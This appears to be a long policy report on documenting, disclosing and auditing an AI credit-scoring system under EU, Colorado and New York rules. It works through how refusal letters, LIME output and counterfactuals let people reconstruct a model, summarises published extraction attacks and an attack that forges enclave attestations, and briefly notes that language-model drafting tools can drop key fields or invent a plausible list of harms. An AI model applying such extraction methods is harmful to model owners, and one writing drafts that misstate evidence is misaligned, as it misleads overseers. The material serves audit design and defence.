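Each reference should name the version it relies on, because a standard or annex number alone can lead an auditor to the wrong text. In the 2025 draft of the European standard EN 18286, prEN 18229-2 is the draft on accuracy and robustness, but on Luxembourg's list of July 2026 the same number belongs to the draft on transparency. The EN 18286 draft also refers to Annex F of the risk-management draft for more on fundamental rights, but the May 2026 version of the risk-management draft has no Annex F and covers the subject in Annex C.

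### Machine-readable records and AI drafts

People can maintain these links by hand for a dozen harms, but probably not for a hundred. AI Cards, a format that Golpayegani and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines a visual summary for people with a machine-readable description of the system, its risks and its safeguards. The machine-readable part uses a shared vocabulary, so software at another organisation can distinguish a risk from a safeguard without someone explaining the file.

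The lender could start with something much simpler:

```
id:        H-07, version 3
harm:      creditworthy applicant refused
model:     version 4
limit:     gap of 3 points, whole interval below it
result:    gap of 5.0, interval 1.7 to 8.3
evidence:  evaluation report 1, row H-07
used in:   Article 27 assessment, version 1, element 4
           risk register, version 5
           refusal letter, version 6
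```

When the provider releases version 5 of the model, software can list every document that relies on results from version 4. It can also reject a status of "limit met" when the interval reaches 8.3. But it can't determine whether the group labels are accurate or whether the lender overlooked a harm, and a neat record may make people less likely to check.

Language models can turn such records into prose for each assessment. They save time on the descriptive parts but can leave fields out, as the MetaGAI tests showed. In an impact assessment, the missing field could be the one that identifies the group harmed most. A model can also produce a plausible list of harms for any lender, which will look as though someone consulted debt advisers even if no one did.

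The software should therefore copy facts from the records, and named people should write the judgements, such as whether a residual risk is acceptable. The lender can check the drafting in two quick steps. First, it changes the gap from 5 points to 7 in a copy of the record and confirms that every draft changes to match. Then it deletes the test result and confirms that "not tested" appears in the drafts. If a draft contains a reassuring sentence instead, the lender shouldn't use the tool for assessments.

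### What the paperwork costs

Figures on cost are scarce and weak. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the Commission estimated extra compliance costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This estimate is second-hand and doesn't show how much would go on documents. Even if the lender paid the higher amount alone, it would come to about €1 per application in the first year. A small town with 300 housing applications would pay about €135 for each.

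Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized providers can meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked companies. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts can be simplified. It must also issue guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start for credit scoring.

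Sharing evidence should save time, though the amount is a guess. Suppose the lender has 12 harms and six processes, and describing one harm for one process takes two hours. Separate write-ups would take 144 hours. If each harm instead has a shared record that takes three hours to write and half an hour to adapt for each process, the total is 72 hours. The TechOps interviews suggest that staff would welcome less duplication, but they can't measure how many hours it would save.

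Sharing also has a drawback, because one wrong figure spreads to all six processes. If the lender has underestimated the number of creditworthy people in group B, all six repeat the mistake, whereas teams working separately might have noticed that their estimates differed. The lender can use a few of the 72 hours it saved to have someone outside the evaluation team recalculate the most important figures from the raw files, starting with the number of people exposed to each harm.

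## Supporting claims without disclosing the model

A colleague outside the evaluation team can recalculate the lender's figures because the lender owns the files, but nobody outside the provider can check the scoring model this way. If the lender reports that version 4 refuses 15% of creditworthy people in group B, an applicant or regulator has to trust that figure unless the provider can support it without disclosing the model. How much the provider should reveal depends on who is asking and what they could do with the information.

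### What needs protecting, and from whom

A rival could copy the invented model's weights, which are the four numbers in its formula (560, −3, 2 and −20). The source code around them may show how the provider cleans its data and where its security is weak, which would interest both a thief and a competitor. The training data contains the records of past borrowers, who would suffer most from a leak. Thresholds, such as the 60-month cap on time in the job, could help a dishonest applicant decide which answer to falsify. Other applicants' files need protection from almost everyone, including an auditor who doesn't need their names.

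Much of this information isn't a company's to withhold, though companies tend to treat all of it as one secret. The lender owns the pass mark of 500 and can publish it without asking the provider, and an applicant's own file isn't secret from that applicant.

The records that make a system checkable can also expose people's private information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, describes this as a paradox: a medical AI agent needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. The report calls on researchers to develop remedies, including layered records and role-based access. It also suggests a good test, which is whether each reader can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

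### Five levels of disclosure

| Reader | What the reader gets | What stays confidential | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, type of model, list of inputs, error rates by group, known limitations | Weights, code, all individual files | None |
| Affected person | Own data, reasons in order, advice, outcome of any review; the score where the law requires it | Points for each factor; other people's data | Proof of identity |
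| Deployer | Instructions, test reports, version log, the ability to submit files | Weights, code, training records | Contract that forbids copying |
| Auditor under confidentiality | Supervised access to weights and code; sample files without names | Whatever the audit question does not need | Confidentiality agreement; a secure room or computer |
| Regulator | Technical documentation and test data; source code if the legal conditions are met | Only what the law protects | Legal duty of confidentiality |

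EU law already uses a similar scheme for general-purpose models. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe separate channels for regulators, for companies that build on a model and for the public, with the most sensitive information going to the fewest people. They argue that the public channel could produce formal transparency that nobody can verify, because the Commission's template for summarising training data relies on narrative description. The lender's public page would have the same fault if it said that the provider "tests regularly for fairness" but gave no error rates.

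### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the leading European case on secrecy and explanation, a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. It refused to say more, citing a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. A second court then appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that the calculation could be checked.

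In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives someone in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complicated. If the real assessment differed from the one shown to CK, the company must also explain the difference.

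The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The decision also binds courts elsewhere in the EU that face a similar issue, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

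The SAFE Finance Blog doubts that the Court helped consumers by treating the formula as too complicated for them. That doubt is reasonable, since a debt adviser could read the lender's formula quickly and explain it to many clients. But CK's problem was that the score she saw contradicted the decision she got, and a formula would have helped her only if it was the one the company had used. An authority that can demand the real file is better placed to check that.

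The ruling means the lender has to prepare. The lender doesn't have the formula and can't supply it, so its contract should require the provider to send the material directly, and by a fixed deadline, to an authority that asks for it.

### Who decides what stays secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The provider's weights probably qualify, but the fact that the model uses card utilisation almost certainly doesn't, since most lenders know that such models use it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the transparency that the AI Act requires by claiming that basic functions are proprietary.

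Margoni and King propose reading the AI Act to include the Court's procedure, although the ruling concerned only the GDPR. The provider would have to prove that secrecy is necessary, an authority would decide and record its reasons, and disclosure would remain as full as possible.

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires authorities and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, with exceptions taken from trade-secret law. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and they must secure it, then delete it once they no longer need it. The article may not cover a private auditor hired by the lender, so the lender should put the same duties in the auditor's contract.

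Regulators can't demand source code as a first step either. Article 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a reasoned request and allows access only if the code is necessary to judge whether a high-risk system complies and tests based on the provider's documents have failed to settle the question. The paragraph mentions source code but not weights. In a trained model the weights largely determine the score, and the same code may serve every customer, so a regulator with only the code could learn very little about this lender's refusals.

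Colorado leaves the first decision to the developer, which must cite its authority and supply a substitute under the August draft by the Colorado Department of Law. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model would also have to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The draft's withholding rule doesn't send each claim to a regulator for review, as the EU ruling requires under the GDPR, so the quality of the substitute matters more. The provider's entry could read:

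> We are withholding the weights of model version 4 as a trade secret under Colorado Revised Statutes, section 7-74-102(4). Instead, we are supplying the three inputs; written confirmation that lower card utilisation, a longer time in the job and fewer missed payments never reduce the score; a way to resubmit any file with changed values; and error rates by group.

With these substitutes, the lender can still work out the reasons for every refusal. If an entry contained only "a proprietary assessment of creditworthiness", the lender could not write the letters.

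### Four letters reveal the formula

Providers have good reason to worry about what explanations reveal. For example, four refused applicants could compare letters that each state the applicant's score and the values on file.

| Applicant | Card utilisation | Months in job | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 18 | 1 | 396 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 430 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 2 | 340 |
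| 4 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 430 |

They guess that the score has the form k + au + bt + cm, with four unknown numbers. Subtracting the first applicant's equation from each of the others removes k:

- −10a − 8b − c = 34
- 20a + 12b + c = −56
- 10a + 22b − c = 34

Adding the first two lines gives 10a + 4b = −22. Subtracting the third from the first gives −20a − 30b = 0, so a is −1.5 times b. So b = 2, a = −3 and c = −20, and any one of the letters then gives k = 560. The applicants now have the whole formula except the cap on time in the job. A fifth letter to someone with 90 months in the job would expose that too, because the score would be 60 points lower than they expected.

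The four files have to differ in the right ways. If none of the applicants had missed a payment, the letters would contain no information about c.

Other kinds of explanation reveal the model faster. One letter listing the points lost against known reference values would be enough to recover its weights, and so would one LIME explanation. The LIME figures for the applicant who scored 396 were −75, +40 and −10, and dividing them by the standard deviations of 25, 20 and 0.5 gives the weights −3, 2 and −20. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) shows more generally that explanations based on a model's gradients, meaning its sensitivity to each input, reveal the model much faster than its predictions do.

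Advice also reveals information about the model, even without a score. Each plan in the lender's letters is a point close to the boundary between refusal and approval. With three inputs, three exact points in suitable positions determine that boundary, so two people's letters, with two plans each, could be enough to estimate it. The estimate would show how many months in the job make up for a given amount of card debt, which is all an applicant needs to know to try to get approved.

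### Extracting complex models

Models with more inputs and irregular shapes take more effort to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues attacked models on commercial prediction services by sending them chosen inputs and studying the outputs. They needed 1,150 queries and about ten minutes to reconstruct a decision tree trained on German credit data. Hiding the model's confidence figures made copying harder but did not prevent it.

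Counterfactual explanations make a model easier to copy because each one gives the attacker a second, very informative example. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations*, trained copies on the submitted inputs and the counterfactuals returned for them. The copies imitated the original models closely, even with few queries. However, the counterfactuals all lie just beyond the decision boundary, so the copy tends to place the boundary slightly wrong. In *DualCF* (2022), Wang, Qian and Miao corrected this by also requesting a counterfactual for each counterfactual. This gave them a point on each side of the boundary and a better copy for the same number of queries.

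All these attackers could choose their inputs and send as many as their budget allowed, whereas a refused applicant gets one letter about one real file. The experiments are therefore strong grounds for concern about an online tool that lets anybody test "what if" changes, but weaker grounds for concern about letters. Limiting each applicant to three ideas, as the lender does, is sensible because it restricts how much each one can learn, though a group of applicants could still pool their answers.

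### Do disclosed scores let competitors copy the model?

Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to Colorado's October draft partly because a person's score "could be used to reverse-engineer a model's logic". The Chamber would disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself. It gives no example of a company whose model was reverse-engineered from disclosed scores. California's rules go at least as far as Colorado's on this point, since Zweifel-Keegan describes a right of access to both an output and the parameters behind it.

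The four letters show that the Chamber's argument is right for a simple model and exact scores. Recovering even a purely linear model with 250 inputs would take 251 suitable letters, each listing every input, and most real models are not linear. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to donate their reports from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, so it could investigate the secret score. A few thousand people did, and journalists found oddities in the results but did not recover the formula.

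SCHUFA has since published much of what that campaign was looking for. Its new score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA says consumers can calculate it themselves. PwC Legal reports that the old method used about 250 data points, and that under the new one a person with no payment problems gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA's main business is credit information, yet it evidently decided that it could survive without keeping its points table secret. A rival can copy the table but not SCHUFA's records on millions of people. The provider in the lender's example has more to lose from disclosure because it sells only a formula, and the lender supplies the data.

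Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating fell under the new score although their finances had not changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Complaints can't show how common this feeling is, but they show that a person can know how to calculate a score and still not understand why the bureau chose those points.

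On balance, fear of copying is a good reason to keep the points for each factor out of letters and to limit free queries, but a weak reason to hide a person's own score. Without her score, CK would have had no evidence that the company's account of her credit conflicted with the refusal.

### Black-box queries and supervised access

With black-box access, the auditor submits files and reads the scores. The lender tests its letters this way, and it costs little beyond staff time. The test proves how the model treated those files on that day, but not how it treats files nobody submitted. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and return different scores, much as Volkswagen's engines ran differently during emissions tests.

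A few queries are enough to work out this formula, so only the contract keeps it confidential. An auditor who queries the model therefore needs to accept the same terms.

White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals. The auditor could read the formula at the provider's office on a computer with no internet connection, and the provider could check the auditor's notes for secrets before the auditor leaves. Reading the formula would reveal the 60-month cap, which black-box tests could miss if none of them included a long career. An auditor can't simply read the billions of weights in a large language model, but access to them permits stronger tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can use internals to search for failures more effectively and to study their causes.

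Supervised access takes days of expert time on both sides, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such access for companies that develop the most capable models. Only part of the audit team would see some of the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive to share, software could run the analysis and report only the result. The paper divides audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the two highest, which rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible. A loan formula is much easier to inspect than a frontier model, so the lender should not accept infeasibility as an excuse from its provider.

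### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. It lets a provider and an auditor run a test together although neither will show the other its material:

1. They agree on a test program and both inspect it.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly what it loaded.
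3. The provider checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test files.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the totals.

Schnabl and colleagues built such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Slow speed is seldom the obstacle to using these systems. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

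The hardware is the weak point. TEE.fail, an attack researchers presented in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a provider has if it runs the enclave in its own building, so a neutral data centre should host the test.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

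A cryptographic commitment lets a provider commit to a particular model file without disclosing it. The provider uses a function to compute a short fingerprint of the file and publishes the result, which takes almost no effort. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint to check that the file is the same, because even a small change would produce a different fingerprint.

The provider has to add a long random number to the file before taking its fingerprint. If each of the lender's three coefficients were a whole number with a size from 0 to 100, and the constant were a whole number from 0 to 1,000, there would be about a billion possible formulas. Without the random number, a computer trying ten million a second would find the one that matched the fingerprint in under two minutes.

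A commitment proves that the model hasn't changed, and a zero-knowledge proof can also show how it behaves. The provider expresses the calculation as a long list of equations, and software produces a short proof that the committed model satisfies them. Anybody can check the proof without seeing the weights. For example, the lender's provider could prove that its committed formula refuses 400 of the 4,000 people in group A and 75 of the 500 in group B.

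How practical this is depends on the size of the model:

- ExpProof, which Yadav and colleagues presented in 2025, proves that a LIME explanation came from the committed model. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each. A proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, proofs for all 12,000 of the lender's refusals would take 300 hours of computing a year.
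- zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang presented in 2024, proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A test with 4,500 such runs could take up to 47 days on the same equipment.
- ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, also covers training. The provider commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and can then answer questions about either, such as whether the data contains a copyrighted work. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

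Faster methods have probably reduced these times since then. The proofs still can't hide anything that the published result reveals. If the provider proved the exact scores of the four applicants above, their letters would reveal the formula just as before. The provider should instead prove totals, or only that a score fell below 500.

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
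| Black-box queries | How the model scored the files submitted | Low | Misses what nobody submits; enough queries copy the model |
| Supervised white-box access | What the model contains | Days of expert time | Others must trust the auditor |
| Secure enclave | That an agreed test ran on a particular model | Moderate; some technical skill | Attacks on the hardware |
| Commitment | That a model is the same as before | Almost none | No information about behaviour |
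| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced a stated result | Low for small models, high for large ones | Covers only the calculation |

### Why a proved calculation can still mislead

A perfect proof of the group B result would confirm the 5-point gap but reveal nothing about the people whom the old rules turned away. ExpProof could certify a LIME explanation that puts card utilisation first when the lender's specification requires a comparison that puts time in the job first. The inputs can also be wrong: for the applicant whose file still listed a cleared debt, a proof would show that 60% utilisation leads to a score of 396, although the applicant's true utilisation was 20%.

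A provider can also run many tests and prove only the most flattering results. To prevent this, the provider should commit to the model first, and the auditor should choose the test files afterwards.

The tested model may also differ from the one in use. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the chatbot ranking LMArena that was tuned for conversation and differed from the public release. A proof about the submitted version, even if valid, would have been irrelevant to anyone who downloaded the public one. A provider could address this by attaching to every score a proof that it came from the committed model, or by running the live service in an enclave.

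The lender can check more cheaply whether the model has changed since the audit. During the audit, the auditor records the model's scores for 3,600 randomly chosen past applications. Each month the lender resubmits 300 that it hasn't used before and compares the scores. If a changed model scores 1% of applications differently, testing 300 will reveal the change about 95% of the time, while testing 50 would miss it more often than not. The lender should mix the resubmitted applications with ordinary ones so that the provider can't tell which are tests.

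## Auditing the documents

Resubmitting old applications shows whether the provider has changed the model. To check whether the lender follows its own documents, an auditor has to compare them with what the lender did. The auditor can be an outside firm or an employee who has no part in lending. The EU AI Act doesn't require an internal audit, though Damen and colleagues argue that checking a deployer's compliance falls naturally within an internal auditor's job.

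Auditors assess the design of a safeguard separately from its operation. A safeguard is well designed if it would work when everyone followed it, and it operates well if people did follow it throughout the audit period. A rule that allows letters to give "payment history" as a reason is badly designed, so 12,000 letters that comply with it don't show that the safeguard works. The auditor should therefore examine the design first.

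### The procedure

1. Fix the scope and criteria. The auditor writes down which decisions, months, model version and document versions the audit covers, and what counts as a fault. The criteria are the lender's list of legal duties and its own rules.
2. Check that the documents exist and agree with one another. Each needs a version, an owner and claims specific enough to disprove. If the risk register still shows 264 people wrongly refused when the log of objections implies 291, one of the two is out of date.
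3. Trace claims to evidence, and records back to claims. If the provider billed for 1,000 more scores than the lender's logs can account for, some decisions may be missing from the logs.
4. Repeat selected tests. The auditor recalculates the 5-point gap between groups A and B from the raw files, and resubmits some refused applications to see whether the reasons come out in the same order.
5. Sample real cases, following each one from the application to the letter and from any objection to its remedy.
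6. Interview the overseers. Damen and colleagues advise checking that reviewers have the tools, authority and expertise to intervene. An underwriter should work through a file on screen instead of describing the process. If the underwriter remembers overriding the score every week but the log shows three overrides in a year, either the memory or the log is wrong.
7. Report whether each claim holds, fails or remains untested, with the evidence. The lender may correct factual errors in the draft but not the conclusions.
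8. Follow up on a date set in the report, by testing new cases. A memo from the lender about its improvements is not enough.

The report also has to state how much checking supports its conclusions, because readers can't tell from the word "audited" alone. Damen and colleagues suggest following ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. It distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest a claim is false. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has tested enough to state that the claim is correct.

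### What to check in each document

| Document | What the auditor checks | Signs of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation specification | Letters and underwriters' screens use the same reference applicant; resubmitted files give the same order of reasons; raw results of the tests on readers | The pass mark has a later date than the test; no version of the letter ever failed; nearly every letter gives the same reasons |
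| Recourse playbook | Test objections by phone and post reach the right person; times in the log match the original messages; people with reversed refusals received an offer | Reviews that last two minutes; a log that starts only after staff have sorted the objections; no change to the playbook after a year of complaints |
| Harm-linked evaluation report | Figures recalculated from raw files; the limit predates the result; the lender carried out the signed decision | Limits just above the results; "continue to monitor" in every row; no harm marked "not measured" |

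None of these signs proves that anybody acted in bad faith. Nearly every letter might give the same reasons because most refused applicants have high card debt. The auditor should treat a sign as a reason to look at more files.

### How many letters to read

If a fraction p of the year's refusal letters are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen letters are all sound is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With 5% faulty, the chance that 59 letters are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no fault in 59 letters can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are faulty, though that could still mean nearly 600 of the 12,000 letters.

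| Random letters read, all sound | Share of faulty letters, with 95% confidence | Faulty letters still possible in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Under 5% | Up to 599 |
| 299 | Under 1% | Up to 119 |
| About 2,650 | Under 0.1% | Up to 11 |

At 20 minutes a letter, checking 59 letters takes about 20 hours and checking 299 takes about 100. Software can check all 12,000 for simple faults, such as a missing date, so the auditor should spend those hours checking whether the reasons are correct.

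If the auditor finds one bad letter among the 59, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%, or more than 900 letters. The auditor may not swap the bad letter for another or keep drawing until the figure improves. To allow for one bad letter and still support "under 5%", the auditor needs to plan for a sample of 93 from the start.

A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only one group. Suppose that 480 of the letters, or 4%, are in Spanish and that a translation error makes every one of them wrong. A sample of 59 has a 9% chance of containing no Spanish letters. The auditor would then report, correctly, that fewer than 5% of letters are faulty, although every Spanish-speaking applicant received a faulty one. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each language.

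The auditor should draw the sample from the log of decisions, not the archive of letters, because an applicant who never got a letter isn't in the archive. Refusals with scores from 480 to 499 and a missed payment on file are also worth reading, since errors do the most damage there, but the auditor must report these separately because they can't be used to judge the average letter.

### Audit cards

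An audit's reader needs to know who did it and under what conditions. Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card in April 2025 to record this. It has six features:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the findings expire;
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, time, money and computing power they had;
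- how the company chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how outsiders can ask for corrections.

For all six, the card should justify the choices and state assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Twelve described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background. Seven described access or resources. Three mentioned how the company selected the auditors, their contracts or conflicts of interest, and these mentions mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model. No report stated when its findings would expire.

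Many of the 20 were developers' own papers, which were unlikely to describe hiring an auditor, so the results for outside evaluators are more informative. Seven reports came from organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the British and American AI institutes, and none explained how the evaluator was selected or paid. The scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a careful evaluation could score badly.

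Rules on reporting were not much better. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure about selection, payment or conflicts, and two called for disclosure of the auditors' access. Ten experts the team interviewed said such disclosure matters because people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation, which becomes harder as more firms enter the market.

The lender's auditor could complete a card in an hour or two. The expiry entry might state that the findings lapse when the provider releases a new model version, when the lender changes its letter template, or after 12 months.

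### Assurance levels and access

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption fails. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and recommend level 1 for developers of advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The auditor's access should grow with the level and scope of the audit, and can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

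The right-hand column below adapts the idea to the lender, whose simple model makes even the higher levels plausible.

| Level | Audit of an advanced AI developer | Comparable access at the lender and its provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one system's properties; relies heavily on information from the company | Documents, test reports and the ability to submit files |
| 2 | More non-public information; risks across the company | Raw files, logs and interviews at the lender; the provider's test data |
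| 3 | Fewer assumptions; the full range of systems and processes; not yet feasible | The formula, read at the provider's office; interviews with its engineers |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | Level 3, with proof that the live service uses the audited formula |

Level 2 is a sensible aim for the lender, since it already has most of the records. At Level 1, the auditor would only repeat the lender's account of its letters and appeals.

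Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason for somebody else to decide which companies must pay for audits, though it is not an argument against the levels themselves.

### New York's bias audits

New York City tried requiring audits without firm standards for them. Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

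Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group. By convention, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum. Even a good ratio can mean little. In the lender's own test, its model approves 90% of creditworthy people in group A and 85% in group B. The ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, but the lender could not show that it met its own limit.

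The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems, such as the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups, that they met while building software for these audits at the audit firm Eticas.ai.

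In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The rest did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that it did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

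The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, and the students didn't apply, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But a later search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they knew to be public by early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* below 0.8. Reports left out another fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which the rules allow, and most of the missing groups were Indigenous. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

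This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but they had a motive. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more. When a law requires employers to publish audits but lets each employer decide whether the law applies to it, the published audits will tend to be the favorable ones.

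### What enforcement found

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

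The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The check therefore excluded employers that published nothing, where serious violations would be easiest to hide. The lender's auditor would make the same mistake by selecting refusals from the archive of letters.

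The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it mainly responded to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. Enforcement therefore still relies mainly on complaints, which is its main weakness because candidates seldom know that a tool has screened them.

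Enforcement may now become tougher. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, plans to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It isn't yet clear whether this will lead to penalties under Local Law 144.

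### Who pays and who accredits

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, because the company decides whether to hire the auditor again. *Null Compliance* cites research on pollution control that found third-party auditors reporting false data. In one study it cites, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

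The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a refusal letter. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than any that exists for AI audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of all financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that inspects the auditors of public companies.

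The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A certifier that meets these requirements should be competent to assess policies, roles and routines, but it may not be able to test a scoring model for bias or recognise a misleading letter. The lender should therefore also ask for examples of such work.

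The lender can correct some of the incentives without waiting for a law. Its board, not the head of lending, should hire the auditor for a fixed three-year term at a fee agreed in advance. The contract should forbid the auditor from selling the lender other services and let the auditor publish a summary whatever the result. An internal auditor needs similar protection. Damen and colleagues note that internal auditors sometimes have to add an explanation method when a system lacks one. If they do, someone else should audit that method.

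### Do weak audits make bad systems look acceptable?

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. Staufer and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence how the results appear, and that a technically sound evaluation can mislead if the report is selective. In New York, an employer can post a ratio of 0.85 from an audit that the Comptroller's staff would have questioned. A candidate will probably take that as a pass, although the law has no pass mark, and may then be less inclined to complain than if there had been no audit.

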